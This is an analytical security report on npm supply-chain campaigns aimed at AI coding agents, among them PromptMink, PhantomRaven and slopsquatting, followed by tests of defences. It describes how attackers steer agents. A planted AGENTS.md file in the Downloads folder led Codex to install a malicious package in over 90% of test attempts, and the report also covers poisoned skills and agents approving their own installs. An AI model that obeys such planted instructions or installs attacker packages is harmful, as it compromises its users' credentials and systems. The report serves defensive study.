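*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes an npm campaign aimed at people who build cryptocurrency software. ReversingLabs, where Pezo works, named the campaign PromptMink. The attackers published packages in two layers. Packages in the upper layer, such as `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, were bait. They offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. Each bait package had many dependencies. Most were well known, but one or a few came from the lower layer and stole files that often hold passwords and keys. Anyone who installed the bait also installed the malicious packages it depended on.

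This design made the campaign hard to stop. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers published the same code under another name and pointed the bait at the new package. The bait kept its release history and whatever reputation it had gained.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The attackers publish the malicious `@hash-validator/v2`, then the bait `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which starts to depend on it a few versions later |
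| 7 October 2025 | npm removes `@hash-validator/v2`, and the attackers publish the same code as `@validate-sdk/v2` that day |
| 20 November 2025 | The security company JFrog describes part of the campaign, and the attackers switch another bait package to `@validate-sdk/v2` |
| January 2026 | A bot says on a public forum that it used the bait |
| 28 February 2026 | A commit co-authored by Claude Opus adds the bait to a crypto trading project |
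| March 2026 | The attackers rewrite the malware, which now also copies whole projects |

Pezo counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months. A language model seems to have written much of the code. One README still contained a model-generated question about whether to disguise the README as well.

Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group that works for North Korea. The evidence is circumstantial. The attackers targeted cryptocurrency developers, as the group does, used a hosting service and server addresses typical of it, and kept developing one package for six months. Their packages also overlapped with packages from earlier campaigns that researchers had linked to North Korea.

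The Hacker News (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* repeat the attribution, but both rely on ReversingLabs, so they don't confirm it independently. They also give the group different aliases, Shifty Corsair in one and APT37 or Reaper in the other. The attribution is weak evidence of how the package was chosen, since ReversingLabs had already linked the same group to a campaign that deceived human developers with fake job interviews.

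### The commit of 28 February

The trading project is called openpaw-graveyard. Its publisher, Purple Squirrel Media, seems to have built it for a hackathon, a short programming contest. In the project's history, Pezo found the commit (a saved set of changes) that added the dependency. The commit's description listed Claude Opus as a co-author.

Pezo gives conflicting accounts of what the commit added. In his introduction, he says it introduced the malicious package, but in his Q&A he says it added `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which brought in `@validate-sdk/v2`. The second account fits the two-layer design better. If it is right, Claude added a package with no malicious code of its own, and reading that package's code would not have exposed the attack.

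The package, the commit and the co-author line are documented. The co-author line is good evidence that Claude helped make the change, although anyone can type such a line into a commit. The line doesn't show who picked the package. Claude could have found and recommended it, or the user could have named it and asked Claude to write code that uses it.

Pezo also infers that the attackers wrote their documentation to persuade models, and that this worked. He points to the large number of packages and to READMEs full of boasts about how well each package does its job. In his main text he says only that AI coding agents "might have been" the real targets, but in his questions and answers he states outright that the attackers engineered the packages to look ideal to an agent.

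The READMEs fit other explanations equally well. Developers read them too, so an attacker who wanted to fool people would also write good ones. If a model wrote the packages, it may have produced long, enthusiastic documentation without being asked to appeal to other models. Pezo also claims that the packages fooled agents more often than people, but he describes only two cases of use, both involving agents, and gives no count of human victims. As he notes, attackers can test such a lure on a model before releasing it, but he has no evidence that these attackers did.

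The other case gives a little more evidence about why the package was chosen. In January 2026, a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it had created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke. In describing the hardest part, it said that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed. If that is accurate, Zora chose the package because it had that function. But a model's later explanation of its own choice isn't reliable, and Zora's human owner could have suggested the package.

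The attackers first published the bait in September 2025, after the training cutoff that Amplifying lists for Opus 4.6, which was then Anthropic's newest Opus model. If that cutoff is right, Claude could hardly have learned the name in training and must have read it during the work, in a source such as a search result, a project file or the user's request. Of these, only a search result would suggest that the attackers' documentation had reached the model without a person's help.

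### How to tell whether the assistant caused it

An assistant has caused an infection if it introduced the malicious package, the malicious code ran, and the user would not have ended up with the same package anyway. Investigators would need several records to establish this:

- the user's prompt and the project's instruction files, which would show whether a person had already named the package;
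- the session log, which would show whether the agent searched, what it read about the package and which alternatives it considered;
- the project's earlier versions, in case the package was already in a template or in example code;
- records from the computer, to show that the malicious code ran and which program had started the installation.

Even a complete log wouldn't show that the documentation persuaded Claude, because Claude might have read the README but chosen the package for its functions. To test this, researchers could restore the project to its state before the commit and repeat the request many times with the same model. They would use a private copy of npm containing a harmless version of the package, with the original README in half of the runs and a short, plain one in the rest.

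If the agent chose the package in 60 of 100 runs with the original README and in 20 of 100 with the plain one, the documentation would have made a large difference. If it chose the package 60 times with both, the name or the functions would be a better explanation. Further runs without the package would show what the agent would have used instead. Pezo reports no prompt, session log or rerun.

He also doesn't report checking whether Purple Squirrel Media was independent of the attackers. He treats the company as a victim, and nothing he describes suggests otherwise. The check matters because an attacker can build a project that uses a malicious package just to make the package look established. The age of the publisher's account, the publisher's other work and its reaction to a warning would help show whether it was independent.

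The harm is also uncertain. Pezo writes that the attackers gained access to users' wallets when the trading agent ran the malicious code, but he doesn't report a specific theft.

### PhantomRaven and names that models might invent

Koi Security reported the PhantomRaven campaign in October 2025, after finding 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Each package contained only a few harmless lines of code. When someone installed one, npm also fetched a dependency from the attacker's server rather than the npm registry, and that dependency collected information about the computer and its user. npm's website listed the packages as having no dependencies.

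The downloads average about 680 per package. By Eriksen's estimate of background downloads, a package would need seven to eleven versions to reach that figure without any real users. Some of the packages probably had fewer versions, so background downloads may explain only part of the total.

Koi calls the campaign slopsquatting and says the attacker registered package names that AI assistants had invented. Koi's examples are shortened forms of real package names, which a model could plausibly produce. Koi also says it found other developers' packages that depend on PhantomRaven packages, and that these developers had followed AI recommendations. But a list of dependencies doesn't show why a developer added them. Koi published no conversations in which an assistant suggested these names, and no test of how often models suggest them.

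Many of the names look like those of companies' internal packages, which suggests dependency confusion instead. Eight of Koi's 126 names begin with "airbnb" and seven with "@gitlab". A model is unlikely to suggest such names for an ordinary programming task. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* describes a package in the campaign whose version number jumped from 1.0.3 to 99.0.0. Very high version numbers are common in dependency confusion, because a company's tools may select the highest version they can find.

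*The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) reports another 88 packages that the same author published between November 2025 and February 2026. Misal and Raj, who work for the security company Endor Labs, also call this slopsquatting. But they say the packages' author chose one large group of names in the hope that developers would type a package's name without its prefix, a mistake people make without help from a model.

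After the researchers published their findings, the packages' author contacted them and denied any malicious intent. The author said the packages collected data to show companies that their automated build systems were vulnerable, either in private warnings or in bug bounty claims. This explanation doesn't involve AI assistants. It also fits the company names, since companies pay the bounties.

Misal and Raj didn't fully accept the defence, because the packages collected more than a demonstration required, didn't identify themselves as research, and came from more than 50 disposable accounts. But they softened their wording and noted that the code didn't seem to have taken any actual passwords or keys, whereas Koi had said that it stole login tokens. They compared the code from all four waves of packages and found it identical apart from two lines containing a server address, so their finding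 also applies to the samples they obtained from Koi's original wave. However, the author could change the code on the server at any time, so nobody can be sure what every user received.

### The case of unused-imports

One of Koi's examples, `unused-imports`, has become a common illustration of slopsquatting. Its name resembles that of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real add-on for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. OSV's public advisory on `unused-imports`, *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)*, is dated 27 October 2025.

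In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas, who works for Aikido Security, reports that `unused-imports` was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and that npm had replaced the package with a placeholder. npm probably did this soon after the advisory, in which case the February downloads infected nobody. But they suggest that some people or programs were still requesting a package by that name.

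Durnas illustrates the danger with an imagined example in which Claude asks for permission to install `unused-imports`. Durnas gives three possible explanations for the actual downloads. Developers might be following AI recommendations, they might have found the name in old documentation or forum posts, or projects that already depended on the package might be reinstalling it. About 33 projects each reinstalling it daily would produce 233 downloads a week. Durnas also says nobody can prove why the attacker chose the name.

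Users of the real add-on write `unused-imports` in ESLint's configuration file, according to its npm page, *eslint-plugin-unused-imports*. Someone who copies a configuration from another project and gets an error could easily mistake that for the package's name and try to install it. Models could make the same mistake after seeing many such files in training.

The real add-on is downloaded about 4.2 million times a week, roughly 18,000 times as often as the false one. Most of those 4.2 million downloads are automatic reinstallations, so the ratio doesn't measure how often people get the name wrong. But with so many users, even a rare human mistake could account for a few hundred downloads.

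To test whether models contribute, researchers could ask several assistants to set up this ESLint feature a few hundred times and count how often they try to install the short name. Neither Koi nor Durnas describes such a test. A high count would show only that assistants could have caused downloads. Linking an assistant to a particular infection would still require the infected user's session log.

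### Cases from August to November 2026

In August 2026, someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm over about two days. OpenSourceMalware calls this AI slopsquatting in the title of its report, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, but in the text it says only that the package names appear to be either AI slopsquatting or randomly generated. It does not show that a model produced any of the names. It also connects the campaign to an earlier one that focused on Russian financial companies and mobile payments.

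Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes the same campaign without mentioning invented names. According to Sonatype, the attacker combined a few recurring terms, such as "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later"), with other words. This seems the simpler explanation, because a program can produce hundreds of such names without using a language model.

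Reports also differ on the size of the campaign. OpenSourceMalware lists 788 packages and Sonatype 846 "components", while Socket's *Flooding Dropper* gives 789 different packages and 865 "artifacts". The larger figures probably count multiple versions of some packages separately. These totals measure how much the attacker published and don't show how many computers installed a package or whether an assistant was involved.

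A smaller case from the same month fits slopsquatting much better. Churchill (2026) writes in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* that a coding agent recommended a malicious package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. The company requires staff to check such recommendations by hand. The engineer saw that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install the package.

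In this case, Churchill does say that the assistant chose the package, but is retelling another company's experience. Churchill also says that the model invented the name before the attacker registered it. Confirming that order would require the agent's log and evidence that models had suggested the name before its registration date. Without that evidence, the agent might instead have found the attacker's package through a search, which would be closer to steering.

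The clearest attempt to steer an agent became public in October. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious npm package. Forever's software stopped the attempt.

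This file names the package, so there is little doubt about what its author wanted the agent to install. The researchers also tested the attack, and Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in for the package, and the researchers ran the real one only once, on an isolated machine. For the attack to work, Codex had to be working in the Downloads folder and trust that folder, which it did if the user had worked there before. The rate therefore doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against people who never open Codex in that folder.

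The case doesn't show whether Codex would prefer one package to another, because Codex was following an instruction in the file, as models often did in the laboratory tests with altered skills. Nobody knows who put the file on the computer or how many others received it. The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which worked about half the time, but it redirected the connection between Claude and Anthropic instead of promoting a package.

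Several other attacks that autumn involved coding agents but not their choice of packages. In one, attackers planted a backdoor in a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on a marketplace that Cursor uses. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the copy was available for about 11 hours on 29 October and affected at most 5,000 Cursor users. These users had wanted the genuine extension, and no model had recommended the tampered copy.

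Attackers have also copied popular skills and added malicious instructions or software. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million installs. That total can count the same user many times, and Zenity Labs, which found the skills, couldn't say how many people they harmed. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes TrojanPony, a campaign that AIR Security traced to 487 public repositories by 26 November. Hundreds of these were copied skills, some with words such as "improved" added.

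Words like that could influence people as easily as models. In Ye and colleagues' tests, models often accepted package names that suggested a newer version. Neither account contains evidence that an assistant selected the skills, and a user browsing a directory could have picked them.

Amazon has described the trend more cautiously than most of the security companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, quotes Amazon as saying that attackers are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems". This description fits both PromptMink and the planted file, without implying that either method often works.

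### What incident reports leave out

Security companies decide which attacks to investigate, what to call them and which details to put in the headline. They also have products to sell, and an attack that involves AI attracts more attention than another package with a misleading name. Pezo recommends ReversingLabs' own scanner for coding agents, Koi invites readers to book a demonstration, and Durnas recommends a tool from Aikido. Their technical findings may still be sound, and other researchers can check a package's code or publication date, but claims about why somebody installed it are much harder to check.

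Investigators also have to use incomplete records to infer why a package was installed. A registry keeps packages and download totals, and a project's history keeps its changes, but neither normally includes the conversation that led to the installation. An investigator who knows that a package was malicious may suspect that its detailed README was written to trick models, even though harmless packages have detailed READMEs too.

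Pezo's two cases can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody reports the times when an agent found a malicious package and chose another. Agents might have considered these packages twice or ten thousand times. Pezo found both cases because they were public, and agents may also have installed the same packages in private projects that no researcher can search.

AI companies could find out more easily, if they keep session logs and their privacy rules allow them to search those logs. They could look for the names of the 60 PromptMink packages and count how often an agent read about one, recommended it or installed it. They could also count how often the user had mentioned the name first.

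## Tests of defences

Most defences that researchers have tested are meant to make models invent fewer package names. That can reduce slopsquatting but not steering, because a steered model names a package that exists. Checks before installation and restrictions on coding agents could work against both attacks, but researchers have tested them much less.

### Changing the model

Spracklen and colleagues tested three defences on two open models from their 2024 study. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B had been among the models that invented the fewest package names, and CodeLlama 7B among those that invented the most.

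For retrieval, the researchers built a database of 65,000 statements about which questions each popular PyPI package could help answer. Before a model recommended packages, a search program added the five most relevant statements to the prompt. For self-checking, the model judged whether the packages it had named were valid. If it judged any invalid, it answered again without them, up to five times. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models further on answers from the original experiment, with the invented names removed. The table shows the share of package names that did not exist.

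| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, which tended to classify any package as valid. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the combined improvement but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, DeepSeek's share of correct solutions fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Few developers would accept a model that solves half as many problems to get fewer invented package names, especially since they can catch many of those names in other ways.

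Retrieval and self-checking, which leave the model unchanged, give widely varying results. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested both on eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, asked to recommend packages in four programming languages. Retrieval lowered the average rate of invented package names from 29.7% to 18.1%. The rate fell by 10.7 percentage points for Python and by more than 20 for Ruby and Rust, but rose by 12.7 for JavaScript. One small Gemma model's JavaScript rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The study suggests that the npm search index or its settings may need checking, but doesn't establish the cause of the increase.

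Self-checking lowered the average to 25.6%, no better than setting the temperature to zero, which takes no extra work. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, self-checking lowered the rate by three percentage points in the older study but more than doubled it for Python in the newer one, from 12.6% to 26.4%. A team that adopts either method would need to test it with its own model and language.

A low rate of invented packages can also mean that a model recommends very little. Nudging, in which a second model supplies the next words whenever the first is unsure, lowered the rate for Python slightly, but it cut the number of packages named from about 80,000 to fewer than 18,000. The study therefore also scored whether the recommended packages suited the task. Setting the temperature to zero gave the best average balance between useful recommendations and few invented packages.

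### Unlearning with the registry as judge

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to fine-tune models without making the code they write worse. They used unlearning, which is further training that suppresses a particular behaviour, in this case inventing package names. The model writes code and lists the packages it needs, and a program checks each name against a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes registered names more likely and unregistered ones less likely, while keeping the model's other output close to what it was. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the prompt and the process continues.

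The method reduced the rate of invented names from 21.23% to 2.56% for a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on programming tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%, a much smaller drop than DeepSeek's in the earlier fine-tuning experiment.

The tests were narrow, though. The researchers trained on 20 Python prompts, chosen because they led to many invented names, and tested on 40 new rewordings of the same prompts. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when the prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to different programming tasks.

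The method also depends on the registry listing only genuine packages. If an attacker registers an invented name before the researchers copy PyPI's list, the program treats the name as valid and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues warn that nothing in the process would reveal the mistake and recommend using a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such names. An older copy would omit recent registrations by attackers, but also genuine new packages, which the model would then learn to avoid.

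Few invented names would currently cause this problem, since Churilov found that people had registered only about 1% of the ones in his test. But the registered names matter most, because an install command that uses one will succeed.

### Why existence proves little

The simplest check before installation is to look up the package name in the registry. If nobody has registered it, the install would fail anyway, so the check mainly saves the user an error message. It can also keep the name out of project files and documentation, where it might do harm if an attacker registered it later. The check doesn't catch a name that an attacker has already registered, because the lookup succeeds.

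In the PDF example from the beginning, `tabula` passes the check even though the user needs `tabula-py`, and it would still pass if its owner were malicious.

Raj and Sahu therefore added a second step to their detector. This step looks up each name on PyPI and uses ten features to estimate whether the package is suspicious. The features include the length of the name, its similarity to popular names, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. If the detector flags a package, the model tries again, and a larger model takes over if the second attempt also fails.

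Raj and Sahu tested the system with 300 coding requests, about a third of them designed to provoke invented packages. The small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave an answer with no flagged packages on the first attempt in 186 cases and on the second in another 28. The larger model, also a Llama, succeeded on 14 of the 85 requests it received, bringing the total to 228 (76%). For the other 72, the user would have seen a warning. Raj and Sahu suggest using a backup model from a different family, since related models seem to make the same mistakes.

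The detector raised 179 flags, 90 of them for packages that exist on PyPI. Many of these 90 may be false alarms, because 50 are for `pil`, `faiss` and `tabula`. Apart from capitalisation, these are the names that programs use to import the genuine packages Pillow, faiss-cpu and tabula-py. Raj and Sahu, however, take the 90 flags to mean that about half of the models' invented names already belonged to lookalikes or poor-quality packages.

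The detector uses a list to translate import names into package names, but only if PyPI has no package with the import name. Raj and Sahu chose this deliberately, because if the detector always translated `cv2` into `opencv-python`, for example, it would approve an install command for a malicious package called `cv2`. Checking import statements and install commands separately would probably avoid many of the false alarms without approving such commands.

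A determined attacker could also get past the second step. The number of maintainers and the GitHub link account for 82% of the total weight of the detector's ten features. An attacker can add another account as a maintainer. They can also link to someone else's repository, as some malicious packages on PyPI already do. Download counts and stars would be no safer as features, because attackers can inflate them too.

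### Requests that name an invented package

Some requests already contain an invented package name, perhaps from another assistant or faulty documentation. Raj and Sahu gave Llama 3.1 8B ten such prompts, and it refused six without help from the detector. That is encouraging for a small model, but with only ten prompts, its true refusal rate could be from about 26% to 88%.

A much larger test gave worse results. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* used 1,000 prompts per language, each with an instruction to install and use a package that did not exist. In Python, the average of the study's results for the eight models was 73% invented package names. Self-checking reduced this to 53% and retrieval to 38%. With retrieval, one Gemma model's rate fell from 77.2% to 11.4%, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 71.4% to 60.8%.

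Changing how the models generated each word gave little reliable protection, because none of those methods checks whether a package exists. Retrieval can supply that information, but its reliability depends on the source. A search of all of PyPI, for example, could return a package that an attacker has registered.

### Language models as malware detectors

Another option is to have a language model read the package's code before anyone installs it. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, 12 of them open, with several prompt wordings and temperatures. They measured recall, the share of malicious packages that a model flagged, and precision, the share of flagged packages that were malicious.

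The models missed few malicious packages but raised many false alarms. Recall was below 50% in only 1.6% of the set-ups, while precision was below 50% in 51% of them. Results depended on the set-up. With one style of prompt, Qwen3 Coder's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was zero at a temperature of 0 and perfect at a temperature of 1. Including worked examples in the prompt lowered the average score from 0.74 to 0.23. GPT-4.1, the only commercial model, had the highest average score, 0.99.

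These scores come from ten malicious packages and 93 harmless ones, with one file from each, so missing one malicious package lowers recall by ten points. The harmless packages were all short, with 20 to 260 lines of code. Longer packages might be harder to judge, as they were in a second test, which asked the models to identify the signs that made a package malicious.

That test used 370 malicious packages, and the models missed 75% of the typosquatting cases and 79% of the suspicious dependencies. A model given only a package's code has no information about which similar names are popular or what the dependencies contain. To detect PromptMink's bait packages, it would also have needed the code of their dependencies.

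False alarms become a bigger problem outside the laboratory, because malicious packages are rarer there. Suppose a company scans 100,000 packages, one in 1,000 of which is malicious. The scanner catches 95% of the malicious packages and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

- Of the 100 malicious packages, it catches 95.
- Of the 99,900 harmless packages, it wrongly flags 4,995.
- The company therefore gets about 53 false alarms for each malicious package it catches.

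The same scanner would look far better on the study's mix of packages, with about two correct alarms for every false one. In the company's case, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% to get one false alarm for each correct one. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to pick out suspicious packages for people to examine, not to make the final decision. Even that becomes difficult if people have to examine thousands of harmless packages.

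### Approved lists and human approval

With an approved list, a company decides which packages its agents may install and blocks everything else, rather than trying to detect bad packages. This can stop an agent from installing a package that an attacker has registered under an AI-invented name, or one that the agent chose because of planted text, provided the package isn't on the list. The main drawback is delay when a project needs a package that isn't on the list yet.

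The company has to enforce its list of approved packages outside the model, because an agent may ignore an instruction file that tells it to use only those packages, or follow other instructions that it reads later. A stronger arrangement is to block the agent's access to public registries and give it a private registry that contains only approved packages. No one seems to have published measurements yet of how many attacks either arrangement prevents. The planned experiment with approved and prohibited libraries, described earlier, should show how well agents follow lists given as instructions.

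The list also has to cover versions and indirect dependencies. A list that approved litellm by name alone would have let through the malicious release of March 2026. A company that had approved a PromptMink bait package would have received whatever malicious dependency the attackers added next. Approving exact versions of a package and everything it depends on would prevent both, but somebody would then have to review every update.

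Some agents also let users add hooks, which are programs that run automatically at fixed points in the agent's work and can block an action. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a hook from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, the series of attack tests mentioned earlier. The hook blocks `pip install` commands that name misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages, and it stopped 10 of the 11 attacks tried. This result is promising, but the *Setup Complete* researchers designed both the hook and the attacks. The hook also checks only install commands, although an agent can also write a dependency directly into a project file.

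Other tools, such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, block packages listed in a malware database. They can stop a known malicious package however the agent chose it, but they can't block a new one until somebody has reported it.

Human approval can catch malicious packages that these programs miss, such as the one the engineer at Softjourn rejected. That is a single reported success, and companies have less reason to publicise cases where a reviewer approved malware. The attacker could also have made that package look more trustworthy by inflating its downloads and waiting a few weeks. Nobody seems to have tested how often reviewers reject malicious packages that an agent proposes, or whether they become less careful after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

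Approval helps only if the agent can't grant it to itself. An agent with unrestricted access to the command line could approve npm's install scripts itself.

### The newest release or a vetted one

YUL, the program that gives Sharma and colleagues' paper its name, addresses a different weakness, which is that models often recall old versions of packages. These may have security flaws that later versions have fixed. YUL is a hook that compares each dependency an agent tries to add with the latest release in the registry. If the version is out of date or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and tells the agent what to correct.

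The researchers tested it on 60 tasks covering six package systems, running each task three times. The agents were Claude Code, using Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers counted only runs in which the agent added the package the task was meant to elicit.

| Result | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated version chosen without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
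| GitHub Actions only | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven only (Java packages) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| PyPI and npm only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |
| Outdated choices corrected with YUL | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

Most of the outdated versions were in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for projects on GitHub. It has no install command that would find the latest version, so both models wrote version numbers from memory. Neither model chose an outdated version from PyPI or npm, where the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release, or specified a range that included it. YUL would therefore have had little to correct in the Python and JavaScript projects that most studies in this field examine.

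YUL's few failures had several causes. It missed two dependencies because the agent had declared them in a part of the project file that YUL doesn't read. In another case, the agent needed an older version for compatibility. In the two DeepSeek failures, the model treated YUL's message as untrustworthy after it recommended versions newer than the model's training data. DeepSeek flagged the message as a possible planted instruction in 11 runs, but usually accepted the advice in the end. Opus didn't flag the messages this way, probably because Claude Code instructs it to treat messages from hooks as if they came from the user.

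YUL also blocks invented names. Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up, and YUL stopped the change. They report only this one demonstration and give no success rate. If an attacker had registered the name, YUL would have found a package with a current version and let it through.

Insisting on the latest release can help an attacker who takes over an established package. Companies commonly guard against this by waiting before they install a new release. The wait gives security companies and other users time to discover a problem, but it also delays security fixes.

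Suppose a company waits seven days before installing any new release, and version 4.1 of a package comes out. If 4.1 fixes a serious flaw, the company's programs keep that flaw for another week. If 4.1 is malicious, the wait may protect the company. YUL would reject version 4.0 as soon as 4.1 came out, which is right if 4.1 fixes a flaw but dangerous if it is malicious. A company that applied both rules unchanged couldn't specify either version during that week.

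One compromise would be to accept the newest release that has completed the waiting period, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The exception should require an independent record of the flaw, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix. Sharma and colleagues describe YUL as always requiring the latest release, so it would have to be changed to allow a waiting period.

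The company should count the days from each release rather than from the package's first appearance. The package `ambar-src` had been on npm for three days when its owners published the malicious version, so a two-day minimum age for packages would have let that version through immediately.

Waiting also helps only if somebody finds the malware in time. PromptMink's `@validate-sdk/v2` first appeared in October 2025 and was still reaching projects in February 2026, so a wait of a few days would probably not have stopped it.

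### What registries can block

Registries can protect everyone who installs from them, including people who have never heard of slopsquatting. PyPI's administrators can prohibit a name so that nobody can register it. They have prohibited `requirements.txt`, for example, because people who leave the `-r` out of `pip install -r requirements.txt` would otherwise install whatever package had that name. They could also prohibit names that models often invent.

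Churilov's results give a rough idea of how much registries could achieve by blocking invented names. If the registries had blocked the 104 names that all five of his models invented, 42% of the invented mentions could not have led to a malicious package. Covering the rest would have meant blocking more than 2,000 other names. New models may invent different names, so the registries would have to repeat the tests. Each block also takes away a name that a genuine project might want.

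When npm removes a malicious package, it publishes a harmless placeholder under the same name. The placeholder stops other attackers from taking over the name, but it appears only after the attack. It also makes the name look valid to a program that checks only whether a package exists. If researchers extended the unlearning method to npm without excluding placeholders, training could therefore encourage models to suggest those names.

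Neither measure does much to prevent steering, because the attacker chooses the package's name and can switch to one that isn't yet prohibited, as PromptMink's operators did.

### Which defence answers which attack

| Defence | Invented name that an attacker registers | Steering towards an attacker's package | Malicious release of an established package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or unlearning | Makes the model less likely to give the name, unless training treats it as valid | No | No |
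| Registry lookup | Only before the attacker registers the name | No | No |
| Scanner for suspicious packages | Sometimes, with false alarms | Sometimes, but may miss malicious dependencies | Sometimes |
| Enforced approved list | Yes, if the package isn't on it | Yes, if the package isn't on it | Only if the list specifies safe versions |
| Human approval | Sometimes; no measured rate | Sometimes; no measured rate | Sometimes; no measured rate |
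| Waiting period | Only if someone finds the malware in time | Only if someone finds the malware in time | Only if someone finds the malware in time |
| YUL | Only before the attacker registers the name | No | No, and it may insist on the malicious release |
| Prohibited name | Yes, if the registry acts first | Rarely | No |
| Security placeholder | Only after the registry removes the malware | Only until the attacker uses another name | No |
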